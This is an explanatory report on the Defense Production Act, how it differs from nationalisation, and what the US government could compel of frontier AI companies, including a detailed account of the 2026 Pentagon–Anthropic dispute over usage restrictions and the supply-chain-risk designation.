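# The Defense Production Act and nationalisation: what the US government can require of private AI companies

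## What is the Defense Production Act, and what counts as nationalisation?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (the Act) is a US law that lets the president direct parts of private industry for national defence. Its best-known power is to make a company accept a government order and fill it before other customers' orders. The company may have to supply something it would rather have kept back, or supply it sooner than planned, but the same shareholders still own it and the same managers still run it. Under nationalisation, the state takes ownership of the company, replaces the people who make its decisions, or does both.

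The difference began to matter for AI companies in 2026. That September, President Donald Trump said the Act and existing national security laws already gave the federal government the power to rein in threats from AI (Phillips, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, 2026). Experts warned that nobody had tested such tools against frontier models, the most capable general AI systems. The Act was due to expire that December unless Congress renewed it.

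### Why Congress passed the Act

North Korean forces invaded South Korea on June 25, 1950. American factories had by then gone back to making civilian goods, and even the tools for making more military equipment were scarce, according to the History News Network's *Why Congress Passed the Defense Production Act in 1950*. On July 19, President Harry Truman set out the economic problem in a message to Congress (Truman Library, 1950). He wanted about ten billion dollars of new military spending in an economy that produced nearly 270 billion dollars a year. Military purchases would have to grow faster than total output could, and steel mills already running at capacity could not meet existing demand. If the government relied on money alone, the army would bid against builders and manufacturers for the same steel, and prices would rise.

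Truman therefore asked for powers to put military orders first, allocate materials, limit non-essential uses, stop hoarding and requisition supplies, along with loans and guarantees to expand production. He did not ask for price controls, but seven weeks later Congress gave him all the powers he requested, plus control over prices and wages. The *Defense Production Act of 1950* declared that the country had to divert materials and facilities from civilian to military use, and that the president should do so, as far as practicable, within "the American system of competitive enterprise". Private companies would keep producing goods such as steel, but the government would have a say in who got them first.

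The original statute had seven parts, called titles. Four of them, covering requisition of property, prices and wages, labour disputes, and credit, lapsed after the Korean War, and Congress formally repealed them in 2009, as the notes to the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2023) record. Levin (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*, testimony to a House subcommittee from an analyst at Congress's own research service, describes the three that survive:

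- Title I, on priorities and allocations, lets the president require businesses to accept certain orders and perform them first, and lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities.
- Title III, on financial incentives, lets the president expand the supply of essential goods through loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies.
- Title VII defines the Act's terms, lets the government demand information from companies, and gives companies a defence against some antitrust and contract claims when they cooperate under voluntary agreements that the government has approved.

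### How wide "national defense" has become

Title I covers whatever the president "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", so its scope depends on how "national defense" is defined. The definition in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) extends well beyond the armed forces. It covers military and energy production, construction, stockpiling, space, homeland security, help for other countries' armed forces or critical infrastructure, and activities directly related to any of these. It also includes emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the federal disaster-relief law, and work to protect or restore critical infrastructure at home.

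Congress added construction, stockpiling and foreign military assistance to this list in 1953, space in 1970, emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. Some of the terms in the definition are broad. "Critical infrastructure" means physical or "cyber-based" systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, which here includes the economy and public health. A large data centre could plausibly qualify. The Act also defines a "critical technology" as any technology that the president designates as essential to the national defence.

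The government has used the Act for more than military supplies, as its text allows. According to Levin, the Federal Emergency Management Agency issued 515 priority orders and contracts in about three months after the 2017 hurricanes, for purposes such as building housing and repairing electrical systems. In 2022 the Biden administration used Title I to address a shortage of infant formula, which presumably counts as national defence because it concerns public health or emergency preparedness. In April 2026 Trump determined that natural gas pipelines, processing and storage were essential to national defence and used Title III to increase supply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

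In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains of an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" under which administrations of both parties subsidise the industries they favour. The amendments have widened the definition, but it is still a list, and an official who wants to use the Act has to connect the order to something on it. That connection is easy to show when the armed forces want to buy an AI model, but harder to show when the government wants to change how a company sells its models to the public.

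### Who uses the president's powers

The Department of Defense alone issues roughly 300,000 priority orders a year, according to Cecire (2025), in *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act in the Era of Defense Mobilization*. No president could consider each one, so President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13603* (White House, 2012) delegates most of the Act's powers to heads of departments. The law firm Covington, in *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), calls the order the government's operating manual for the Act and stresses that it is a standing arrangement, so nobody has to declare an emergency before using it.

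For Title I, the order divides responsibility among six departments by type of resource. Agriculture is responsible for food, Energy for energy, Health and Human Services for health resources, Transportation for civil transport, and Defense for water. Commerce is responsible for everything else, including AI models and the chips that run them.

A department cannot use this power until someone has determined in writing that the programme it supports is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. The secretary of defense makes that determination for military programmes, the secretary of energy for energy programmes and the secretary of homeland security for the rest. For a military order to an AI company, Defense would therefore make the determination, and Commerce would supply the authority to give the contract priority. Commerce can authorise Defense to place the priority rating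 itself, which is how the Pentagon can issue so many orders even though its own priority authority formally covers only water resources.

Departments can also subpoena information once an official has defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry. Some decisions stay with the president. Under the order, he must approve a finding before any attempt to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The statute also requires him to personally make a determination before Title III purchases and subsidies, a duty the Congressional Research Service describes as non-delegable.

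Trump adjusted these arrangements three times in 2026, without taking AI away from Commerce. In March, the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) gave the secretary of energy a larger share of the powers over domestic energy supply. It also clarified that agency heads may use powers already delegated to them without first making a recommendation to the president, which an earlier order on the energy emergency had left in doubt. Covington read this as a signal that the president expects agency heads to use their powers, and thought the shift towards the Energy Department could eventually affect the supply of energy to AI data centres. In June, the White House's *Presidential Determination and Delegation of Authority Under Section 708* (2026) cited bottlenecks in munitions production and let the secretary of war, the administration's title for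 the secretary of defense, arrange voluntary agreements with industry. In September, a second order on energy, the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), let the secretaries of the interior and energy act independently of each other.

### The two forms of nationalisation

The Act's definitions do not include nationalisation, and people use the word for quite different events. In this report, it covers two. The first is a transfer of ownership, in which the state acquires the company's shares or assets, by agreement or by force of law. The second is a replacement of decision-makers, in which the state replaces the company's directors and managers with its own people or takes over their powers, regardless of who holds the shares.

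Ownership and control of a company can be in different hands because company law already separates them. Shareholders own the company and elect a board of directors, which appoints a chief executive to run it day to day. The state can intervene at either end, in who owns the company or in its daily decisions.

Ownership and control of a company can pass to the government separately. If the Treasury bought every share in an AI company but told the board and chief executive to carry on as before, the state would own the company, though its engineers' work might not change for months. If Congress instead gave a government administrator all the powers of the board, shareholders could still sell their shares and might still receive dividends, but they would lose any say in what the company built or whom it served. A conservatorship works roughly in this second way, with a government-appointed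 body assuming the powers of directors and shareholders without buying the company. So does a seizure, in which the government takes possession of a business and operates it, usually for a time.

Ownership also comes in degrees. A state with a tenth of the shares and no seat on the board has only an investment, but a state with a majority can replace the board and, through it, the company's other decision-makers, even if it never uses that power. According to the Congressional Research Service, a bill before Congress in 2026 would limit equity investments under the Act. This suggests that the bill's drafters expect officials to buy shares with the Act's money.

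### What a frontier AI company has that a government might want

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general AI models. They have little in common with steel mills, and the differences affect what a government order or takeover could achieve.

An AI company's most valuable product is a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The weights are a very large computer file, and whoever holds a copy can run the model. If the government takes a copy, the company still has the original, unlike a mill whose steel is taken, but it loses exclusive possession of the weights.

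A copy of a model can't run without computing capacity, meaning the specialised chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. AI companies rent much of this capacity from cloud providers, so an official who wanted more of it for a military project might have to send the order to Amazon or Microsoft. If the government nationalised an AI company, it would acquire the company's rental contracts but would not own the rented chips and data centres.

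A few thousand staff know how to train the next model and diagnose problems in the present one. Title I has excluded contracts of employment since 1950, so the government can use it to order work from a company but not to order an engineer to stay. Buying the company would not stop staff from leaving either, because employees can resign from a state-owned firm as easily as from a private one. Without them, a government with a copy of the weights would soon have an outdated model, since companies release new ones every few months.

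The company also controls what its models will do, through its usage policy and through training. The usage policy is the set of contract terms that forbid certain uses, such as mass surveillance. Training sets the model's weights, which determine, among other things, which requests the model refuses. Two parties can remove a clause from a contract in an afternoon, but removing a trained refusal requires further training, which takes computing capacity and skilled people. A government that objects to a company's restrictions may therefore be asking for a change of wording or for new engineering work, and it may not know which until it has tried the model.

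### Five questions for telling the two apart

Few arrangements are purely compelled production or purely nationalisation. The following questions were written for this report to help sort them, and no court applies them as a test.

1. **Who owns the company?** The answer covers the shares and also the main assets, since a state could acquire the weights or the data centres and leave the shares alone.
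2. **Who appoints and directs its managers?** What counts is who can dismiss the chief executive and whose instructions the chief executive has to follow.
3. **What exactly does the government order?** An order for a stated quantity of an existing product leaves most business decisions with the company. An order to redesign the product, or to stop selling it to others, leaves fewer.
4. **Who pays, and who bears the losses?** A customer pays a price and the supplier keeps the profit or absorbs the loss. An owner stands to gain or lose from everything the company does.
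5. **How does the arrangement end?** It may end on delivery, on a fixed date, when an official decides that the need has passed, or never.

Most of these questions are easy to answer for an order from the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services used Title I to place a $489.4 million contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators, as Levin told the subcommittee. General Motors' shareholders still owned the company and its board still appointed the managers. The government paid for the ventilators and had no further claim under the contract once it had received the last one.

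In the imagined case, giving an administrator the powers of the board changes who runs the company (the second question) but not who owns it (the first), so the share register would not show the change. An AI company could also keep its owners and managers but be ordered, with no end date, to retrain its models whenever a department asked. The answers to the first two questions would then be unchanged, but the answers to the third and fifth would show that officials were making decisions that normally belong to the people who run the company.

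## What can the government order a company to do under the Act?

Title I's two main powers come from a single sentence in the U.S. Code section *Priority in contracts and orders*. Officials can use the priorities power to issue orders with a priority rating, called rated orders, to any person the president finds capable of the work. They can use the allocation power to issue allocation orders on whatever conditions the president considers necessary or appropriate for national defence.

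That sentence does not specify how long a company has to answer an order or when it can refuse one. Since 2009 Congress has required every department with Title I powers to publish rules on how it uses them. The Commerce Department's rules, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, are in title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations and would govern an order for an AI model or for the chips that run it. Commerce can amend these rules, so a protection that appears only in them is less secure than one in the statute.

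### From purchase order to delivery

Commerce has authorised five agencies to put priority ratings on their own orders, according to *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the system for Commerce. They are the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. Any other agency has to ask for authority first.

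A rated order looks much like an ordinary purchase order, but it must include the rating, a delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count), the signature of someone authorised to sign rated orders, and a statement that the supplier has to follow the regulation.

The rating consists of a priority level, either DO or DX, and a code for the programme that the order supports. A DX order takes precedence over a DO order, and both take precedence over unrated orders. The code does not affect priority. A1 stands for military aircraft and A7 for defence electronics and communications equipment, so a radar set ordered at the DO level would carry the rating DO-A7. Commerce can also issue a directive that takes precedence over every rated order.

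The supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, and must give written reasons for a rejection. In an emergency, the buyer can demand an answer in as little as six hours if a disaster has already happened, or twelve if one is imminent.

A supplier that accepts a rated order needs to change its schedule only if it would otherwise miss the delivery date. In that case, it must delay unrated work, even if that means diverting finished goods that are ready to ship to another customer. When two rated orders of the same level conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first. A supplier that expects to be late must tell the buyer immediately, explain why and give a new date.

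The buyer can also add a rating to a contract the company has already signed, and the company must give the work preference from the day it receives the change. An AI company that already sells to the Pentagon could therefore have to perform a rated contract without having negotiated a new one. The buyer may not use a rating to obtain more than it needs or to obtain it sooner than necessary.

Agencies used this power to place more than 2.5 million ratings in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or roughly 360,000 a year, according to *Defense Production Act*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office. The Defense Department accounts for most of them. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein compares the power to jumping a queue. If the government used it on an AI company, its requests would go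 ahead of other customers' requests for the same model. He considers this use well established, since agencies already rate orders for software and IT services.

### When a supplier must or may refuse

A supplier must normally accept every rated order, but the Code of Federal Regulations forbids it to accept one that it can't fill on time. It must reject a DO order that would interfere with DO or DX orders it has already accepted, and a DX order that would interfere with DX orders it has already accepted. In each case it must offer to fill the order on the earliest date it can. It can't reject a rated order because of a conflict with unrated work, or a DX order because of a conflict with a DO order it has already accepted.

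A supplier may choose to refuse on five other grounds:

- The buyer is unwilling or unable to meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The order is for an item that the supplier does not supply or a service that it does not perform.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
- The buyer, if it is not the US government, makes the item or performs the service itself.
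- Accepting would violate another Commerce order or regulation under the Act or related laws.

The own-use ground could matter to AI companies, which often have models that only their own researchers use. A company that had never sold access to such a model could refuse a rated order for it. If it had sold access to a few customers, it would have to accept rated orders up to the quantity or the share of its output that it had sold in the past two years, whichever was greater. The first two grounds matter more, and lawyers disagree about how they would apply to a model that comes with a usage policy.

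The five grounds for refusing an order apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", and only if the supplier does not discriminate among its customers. As Levin told the House subcommittee, the statute requires companies to accept prioritised orders, and the practical exemptions come from the regulations. Commerce could therefore withdraw a ground for a particular order. The company would then have to argue that the order went beyond the statute itself, which is harder than citing the department's own rules.

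### How a rating travels through the supply chain

A company that accepts a rated order must place rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs to fill that order. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a company with a DO-A3 order for a navigation system must use the same rating for any semiconductors it has to buy, and the chip maker must do the same with its suppliers. A company need not rate purchases under $125,000 or half the government's simplified acquisition threshold, whichever is higher, if it can get timely delivery without a rating.

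Private companies therefore issue rated orders too, although they can only pass on a rating they have received or use one that an official has authorised. An AI company's first rated order might come from a defence contractor that has built the company's model into a military product. The AI company might then have to send a rated order to the cloud provider that rents it chips, and the cloud provider would have to delay other customers' orders if it could not otherwise meet the delivery date.

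A company needs specific authority to use the rating for production equipment or to expand its plant. It could probably use the rating to rent more computing time, but would need that authority to buy servers for a new data centre.

The system also depends on companies knowing the rules. GAO reports that the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services found that companies receiving rated orders did not always understand their duty to pass the rating on to their suppliers. An AI company with mostly commercial customers may never have received a rated order, whereas an established aircraft maker handles them regularly.

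### The power to allocate

A rated order gives one purchase priority over others. With an allocation order, the government controls how suppliers distribute or use something, whether or not it is buying. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions* sets out three types of allocation order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve materials, services or capacity for future rated orders. A directive requires a company to take or refrain from an action, such as cutting production of an item or diverting a facility to another purpose. An allotment caps the quantity that may go to a particular use.

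The wording on directives is broad. It includes orders to stop producing an item, which could be read as a power to shut down an AI model. But Commerce's policy is to allocate only when rated orders can't secure enough supply for national defence, or when relying on them would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the civilian economy. Both conditions concern supply, so an official who thought a model was too dangerous to sell would have difficulty presenting that danger as a shortage.

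Commerce must also prepare a plan before it allocates anything. The plan must describe the problem, list the resources and companies involved, state how much each purpose will receive and assess the effect on the civilian market. Every order needs start and end dates. Commerce must spread the burden equitably among suppliers, may not make any of them give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market, and may not ration goods or services at the retail level.

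Congress added a further condition to the statute itself, now in section 4511(b). During the Korean War, the government used its allocation power to ration aluminium, copper and other materials between military and civilian production, as Rozenshtein recounts. In 1953 Congress generally ended such control over the civilian market but left an exception for severe shortages. The president may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting that market enough to cause appreciable hardship.

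The Congressional Research Service describes this finding as a condition for using Title I at all, but the U.S. Code requires it only for controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The Pentagon can therefore rate an order for its own supply of a model without it. It is less clear when officials would need the finding to control the supply of AI to the public, because the condition applies to a "material". The regulation defines materials to include products, as well as technical information and services ancillary to using them. A model that customers reach over the internet might count as a product or as a service in its own right. If a court decided it was such a service, the president might not need the finding, but he would still have to connect the order to national defence.

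The government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, whose work Rozenshtein cites. The main exception is the COVID-19 pandemic. On March 18, 2020, Trump found that protective equipment, ventilators and other health resources needed to fight the virus met the test for controlling the civilian market. His order let the secretary of health and human services decide how to distribute them nationwide. The Trump and Biden administrations then used the power to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. Cecire notes that reports of federal officials intervening in private and state supply chains caused controversy over the power's scope and how openly the government used it.

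The news site HSToday reported from a GAO review that federal agencies used the Act and related measures more than 100 times for medical supplies during the pandemic, up to September 2021. That total includes priority orders and money to expand production as well as allocations. Even the clearest allocations concerned physical goods that hospitals were running out of, so they are a weak precedent for controlling software.

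Title I also bans hoarding. Under the U.S. Code's *Hoarding of designated scarce materials*, once the president designates a material as scarce, nobody may accumulate more of it than they reasonably need or stockpile it to resell above the market price. A president could in principle designate AI chips, and a company buying them for its own data centres would then have to show that its demand was reasonable.

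### Prices, staff and penalties

Under Title I, the government pays what a comparable customer would pay. Section 4557 of the U.S. Code bars a supplier from charging more for a rated order, or imposing different terms, than it would for a comparable unrated one. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, suppliers do not have to lower their prices or offer better terms than they give comparable customers. The government may not use the Act to impose general price or wage controls unless Congress first passes a joint resolution.

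The exclusion of employment contracts applies both to the government and to companies that pass a rating on to their suppliers. A company can send a rated order to a firm that provides technical services, but can't use one to hire or keep its own staff. If an AI company receives an order for work that only a small team can do, and the team leaves in protest, the company may be unable to deliver. It would have to report the delay, but would have a good defence to a criminal charge, because the offence requires a wilful failure to comply.

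Under the U.S. Code, officials may not use Title I to make a private person assist with chemical or biological warfare capabilities unless the president authorises it. The president has delegated this decision to the secretary of defense, who can't delegate it further. An ordinary contracting officer therefore could not order an AI company to help with such work.

Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a large AI company, but its executives would take the risk of prison seriously. Instead of prosecuting, the government can go to a civil court. Under the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* and the section that follows it, the president can ask for an injunction as soon as he believes that someone has violated the Act or is about to. A company that defied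 the injunction would risk contempt of court, which is probably a more serious threat to a large company than the statutory fine.

### Who is liable when compliance causes harm

A company that puts a rated order first may breach its contracts with other customers. Under section 4557, nobody is liable for damages or penalties for an act or omission that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act. The law firm Haynes Boone explains in *Defense Production Act Lapse* that this protects contractors against breach-of-contract claims from commercial customers whose orders they delay. The protection does not expire when the Act's other powers lapse.

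The Act's protection from liability also applies if a court later finds the order invalid. This gives a company a strong reason to comply first and challenge the order afterwards, because its displaced customers bear the loss if it obeys an unlawful order, but its executives may face prosecution if it refuses a lawful one.

The immunity did not spare two chemical companies heavy legal costs after the Vietnam War. Hercules and Wm. T. Thompson made Agent Orange, a herbicide, for the US military to a government formula. According to the appeals court's opinion on Justia, a legal database, Thompson at first declined to bid for the work, and the government then compelled it to produce the herbicide under the Act. Veterans later sued the manufacturers over injuries they attributed to dioxin, a toxic contaminant. Hercules had learned of the health risks in 1965 and changed its process, and from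 1966 its product contained no measurable dioxin. Both companies still spent heavily on defending and then settling the lawsuits, and they asked the government to reimburse them.

The companies lost in the Supreme Court in *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996). They argued that the government had implicitly guaranteed the formula by dictating it. The Court accepted that when the government supplies specifications, it implicitly warrants that a contractor can perform the contract by following them, but it would not extend that warranty to claims by outsiders after the work was done. Thompson also argued that the government had implicitly promised to cover its losses, because it had forced Thompson to make the product under threat of fines, imposed detailed specifications, known more about the hazards and to some extent seized Thompson's processing facilities. The Court found no such promise.

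The case depends on the difference between immunity and indemnity. Immunity gives a company a defence when someone sues it, while indemnity would oblige the government to reimburse it. A company with a good defence may still have to pay lawyers for years, and may settle rather than risk losing. Suppose the government compelled an AI company to supply a model, a military unit relied on it to identify a target, and the model was wrong. The company could argue that the harm resulted from complying with the order, but unless its contract expressly promised indemnity, it could not count on the government to pay the legal costs of that defence.

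### The power to demand information

Title VII of the Act (section 4555 of the U.S. Code) lets the president gather information from a company even if the government is not buying anything from it. The president can require reports, make the company keep records, inspect its books and premises, and take sworn testimony. If someone defies a subpoena, a federal court can order compliance and punish a refusal as contempt. Wilful violations carry the same maximum penalties as those under Title I. The power continues for two years after the Act lapses.

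Before beginning an inquiry, an official must define its scope and purpose and establish that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. If a company requests confidential treatment, the government may not publish or disclose what it obtains unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defence. This protection would matter a great deal to a company reporting on how it trains or secures its models.

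The Biden administration used this power on AI companies. Its executive order on AI, since rescinded, required them to report on their training activities, model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Rozenshtein thinks this precedent makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not apply to AI at all. It is much weaker support for an order to supply a model, because the companies only had to report on their work and could continue it as before.

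### An invented order for computing capacity

Suppose an AI company can serve 100 units of computing work a day and has sold 90 to private customers at $1,000 each. The Defense Department sends it a DO-rated order for 30 units a day from March 1 to May 31, for the same model and on the same terms. The company has no other rated orders. It has 10 unsold units, so it must take the other 20 from its existing customers.

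| | Before the order | During the order |
|---|---|---|
| Units for private customers | 90 | 70 |
| Units for the government | 0 | 30 |
| Unused units | 10 | 0 |
| Daily income | $90,000 | $100,000 |

The government pays $30,000 a day. If the displaced customers pay only for what they receive, the company's income rises by $10,000 a day, because it has sold its spare capacity. It may lose income later if customers who had to wait move to a competitor.

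The scheduling rules don't rank unrated customers against each other, so the company chooses which of them wait. It could cut everyone's service by about a fifth, or suspend one large customer and leave the rest alone. It could also avoid displacing its own customers by moving 20 units of computing capacity from training its next model, or by renting more from a cloud provider. If it rented capacity, it would have to pass on the DO rating, and the cloud provider's customers might wait instead. The company also continues to set its prices for private customers, hire its staff and decide what to build next.

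A displaced customer could sue for breach of contract, but the company would have a defence under section 4557 because it had delayed the work to comply with the order. That defence covers only the 20 units it needed to take from private customers. If it took 30 and kept its 10 spare units, it would struggle to show that taking the extra 10 resulted from compliance. The company could also challenge the order itself. Rozenshtein, citing the AI law researcher Charlie Bullock, thinks a company would most likely comply under protest while asking a court to suspend the order, which courts can sometimes do within days.

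The result would be different if 75 of the 90 units the company had sold were under earlier DO orders. Only 15 unrated units and 10 unsold ones would then be available, which is five short. The company would have to reject the new DO order for those dates and offer the earliest dates it could meet. If the new order were rated DX, the company would have to accept it and take the last five units from its DO customers.

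Commerce might instead issue a set-aside, requiring the company to reserve 30 units a day for future military orders. Commerce would first have to explain why rated orders were not enough. The company would again have only 70 units to sell to private customers. Until the military orders came in, nobody would be buying the other 30, so its income would fall from $90,000 a day to $70,000. Commerce's allocation rules do not provide for paying a company to keep capacity empty.

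## What happened when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Act?

In the invented example, the Defense Department ordered a model on the company's usual terms. The dispute in February 2026 was over Anthropic's terms. The Pentagon already had Anthropic's model, but it wanted the company to drop two restrictions on military use and raised the Act as one way to make it do so.

Anthropic later sued the government in two courts. The fullest account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, which Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in northern California, issued in August 2026. Lin treated almost all of the chronology as undisputed.

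### Two restrictions and a memorandum

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had a special version, Claude Gov, whose looser usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement.

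Both restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing the policy. On its face, the Pentagon was therefore demanding that Anthropic change the wording, not retrain the model.

The demand dates from the autumn of 2025, when the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum on AI strategy, instructing officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. Exempting Anthropic would then have meant departing from the secretary's own written policy,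 which presumably made a compromise harder.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, continued to negotiate anyway, exchanging emails and draft contract language from December to early March. Lin described the private negotiations as consistently respectful, although by February both sides were also arguing their case in the press.

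### The meeting and the deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, attended and later described the meeting, and the government did not dispute her account. She said Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but told the company that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

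He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, the department might invoke the Act and compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. That would have been compelled production rather than nationalisation, since Anthropic's owners and managers would have stayed in place. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act would have allowed it.

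Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he thought that some uses were beyond what current AI could do safely and reliably, and that in a few cases AI could undermine democratic values.

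In a Truth Social post at 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

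Neither post mentioned the Act. The legal publication Lawfare reported that the administration had "apparently dropped" that threat in favour of the designation and the ban. There is no sign that the government ever issued an order under the Act. None of the measures that Anthropic later challenged was such an order, and Lin mentioned using the Act only as something Hegseth had proposed.

The posts did include something close to an order to supply. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Neither man cited a law that would let him require this. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so nobody had to settle whether such a law existed.

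### What a supply-chain-risk designation does

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received it the next day. He used two statutes. The better known, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for "covered systems", information systems used for purposes such as intelligence, commanding forces or operating weapons. Congress passed section 3252 in 2010 out of fear that a global IT industry left military networks open to attack. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to, or otherwise subvert such a system.

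The secretary must first consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered.

A rated order forces a sale and ends on delivery. A designation is nearly the opposite because it forbids certain sales, and the government pays and receives nothing. Neither changes who owns or runs the company. A designated company can still sell to customers outside the exclusion, but it loses business until officials withdraw the designation or a court intervenes.

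Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Much of this pressure came from measures that section 3252 does not authorise. It does not let the secretary exclude a company from other agencies' contracts, or make defence contractors stop dealing with it on unrelated work. Government lawyers conceded in court that Hegseth had no statutory basis for the ban on commercial activity. Even so, federal agencies had started complying with Trump's order within hours, and contractors had begun reviewing their reliance on Claude.

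### OpenAI takes the business

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. Lin's order mentions the agreement only in passing, through press coverage of a memo Amodei sent his staff that day. Amodei wrote that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater", and he accused both of lying about the issues. He was writing about a rival that had just won business his company was losing, so his description is weak evidence of what the contract contains.

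Hegseth's January memorandum required "any lawful use" language in every AI contract, so OpenAI's presumably has it. If so, the two companies may have differed mainly over where to put the limits. Anthropic wanted them in the contract, where it had no technical means of enforcing them. A safety layer could restrict the military more than Anthropic's clauses did, if it technically controls what the model will do. Even so, the Pentagon would not have conceded in writing that a supplier may forbid a lawful use.

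A willing second supplier also weakened any case for compelling Anthropic, but changing suppliers still took months. In September, the Pentagon was still "poised" to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October, according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

### The case for each side

The government's first argument is that elected officials should decide what the military may do. The president commands the armed forces, and Congress passes the laws that limit surveillance and the use of weapons. If a supplier adds its own limits, an unelected company executive makes part of that decision. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

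The government's other argument is about reliability. Thayer, who writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed a brief on the government's side. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the operational uncertainty when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses. As an example, Michael told the courts that in a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to go beyond a restriction, which would be hard to do in combat. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic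 Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic replied that it was a seller deciding what to sell, based on what it knew about its product. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that lawmakers had not written existing law with AI in mind, so a promise to obey it would not protect Americans from what AI makes possible. Claude might also collect more information about them than its user intended. The company also said dropping the limits would contradict its values and founding purpose. In May, Anthropic's lawyer said that if the Pentagon found these terms unacceptable, it could "just not buy it", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

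Anthropic also denied that it could interfere with the military's work. It cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and a new version replaces the old one only after the Pentagon has tested and approved it. The government produced no evidence to the contrary. Amodei had already confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the model's use in the operation abroad.

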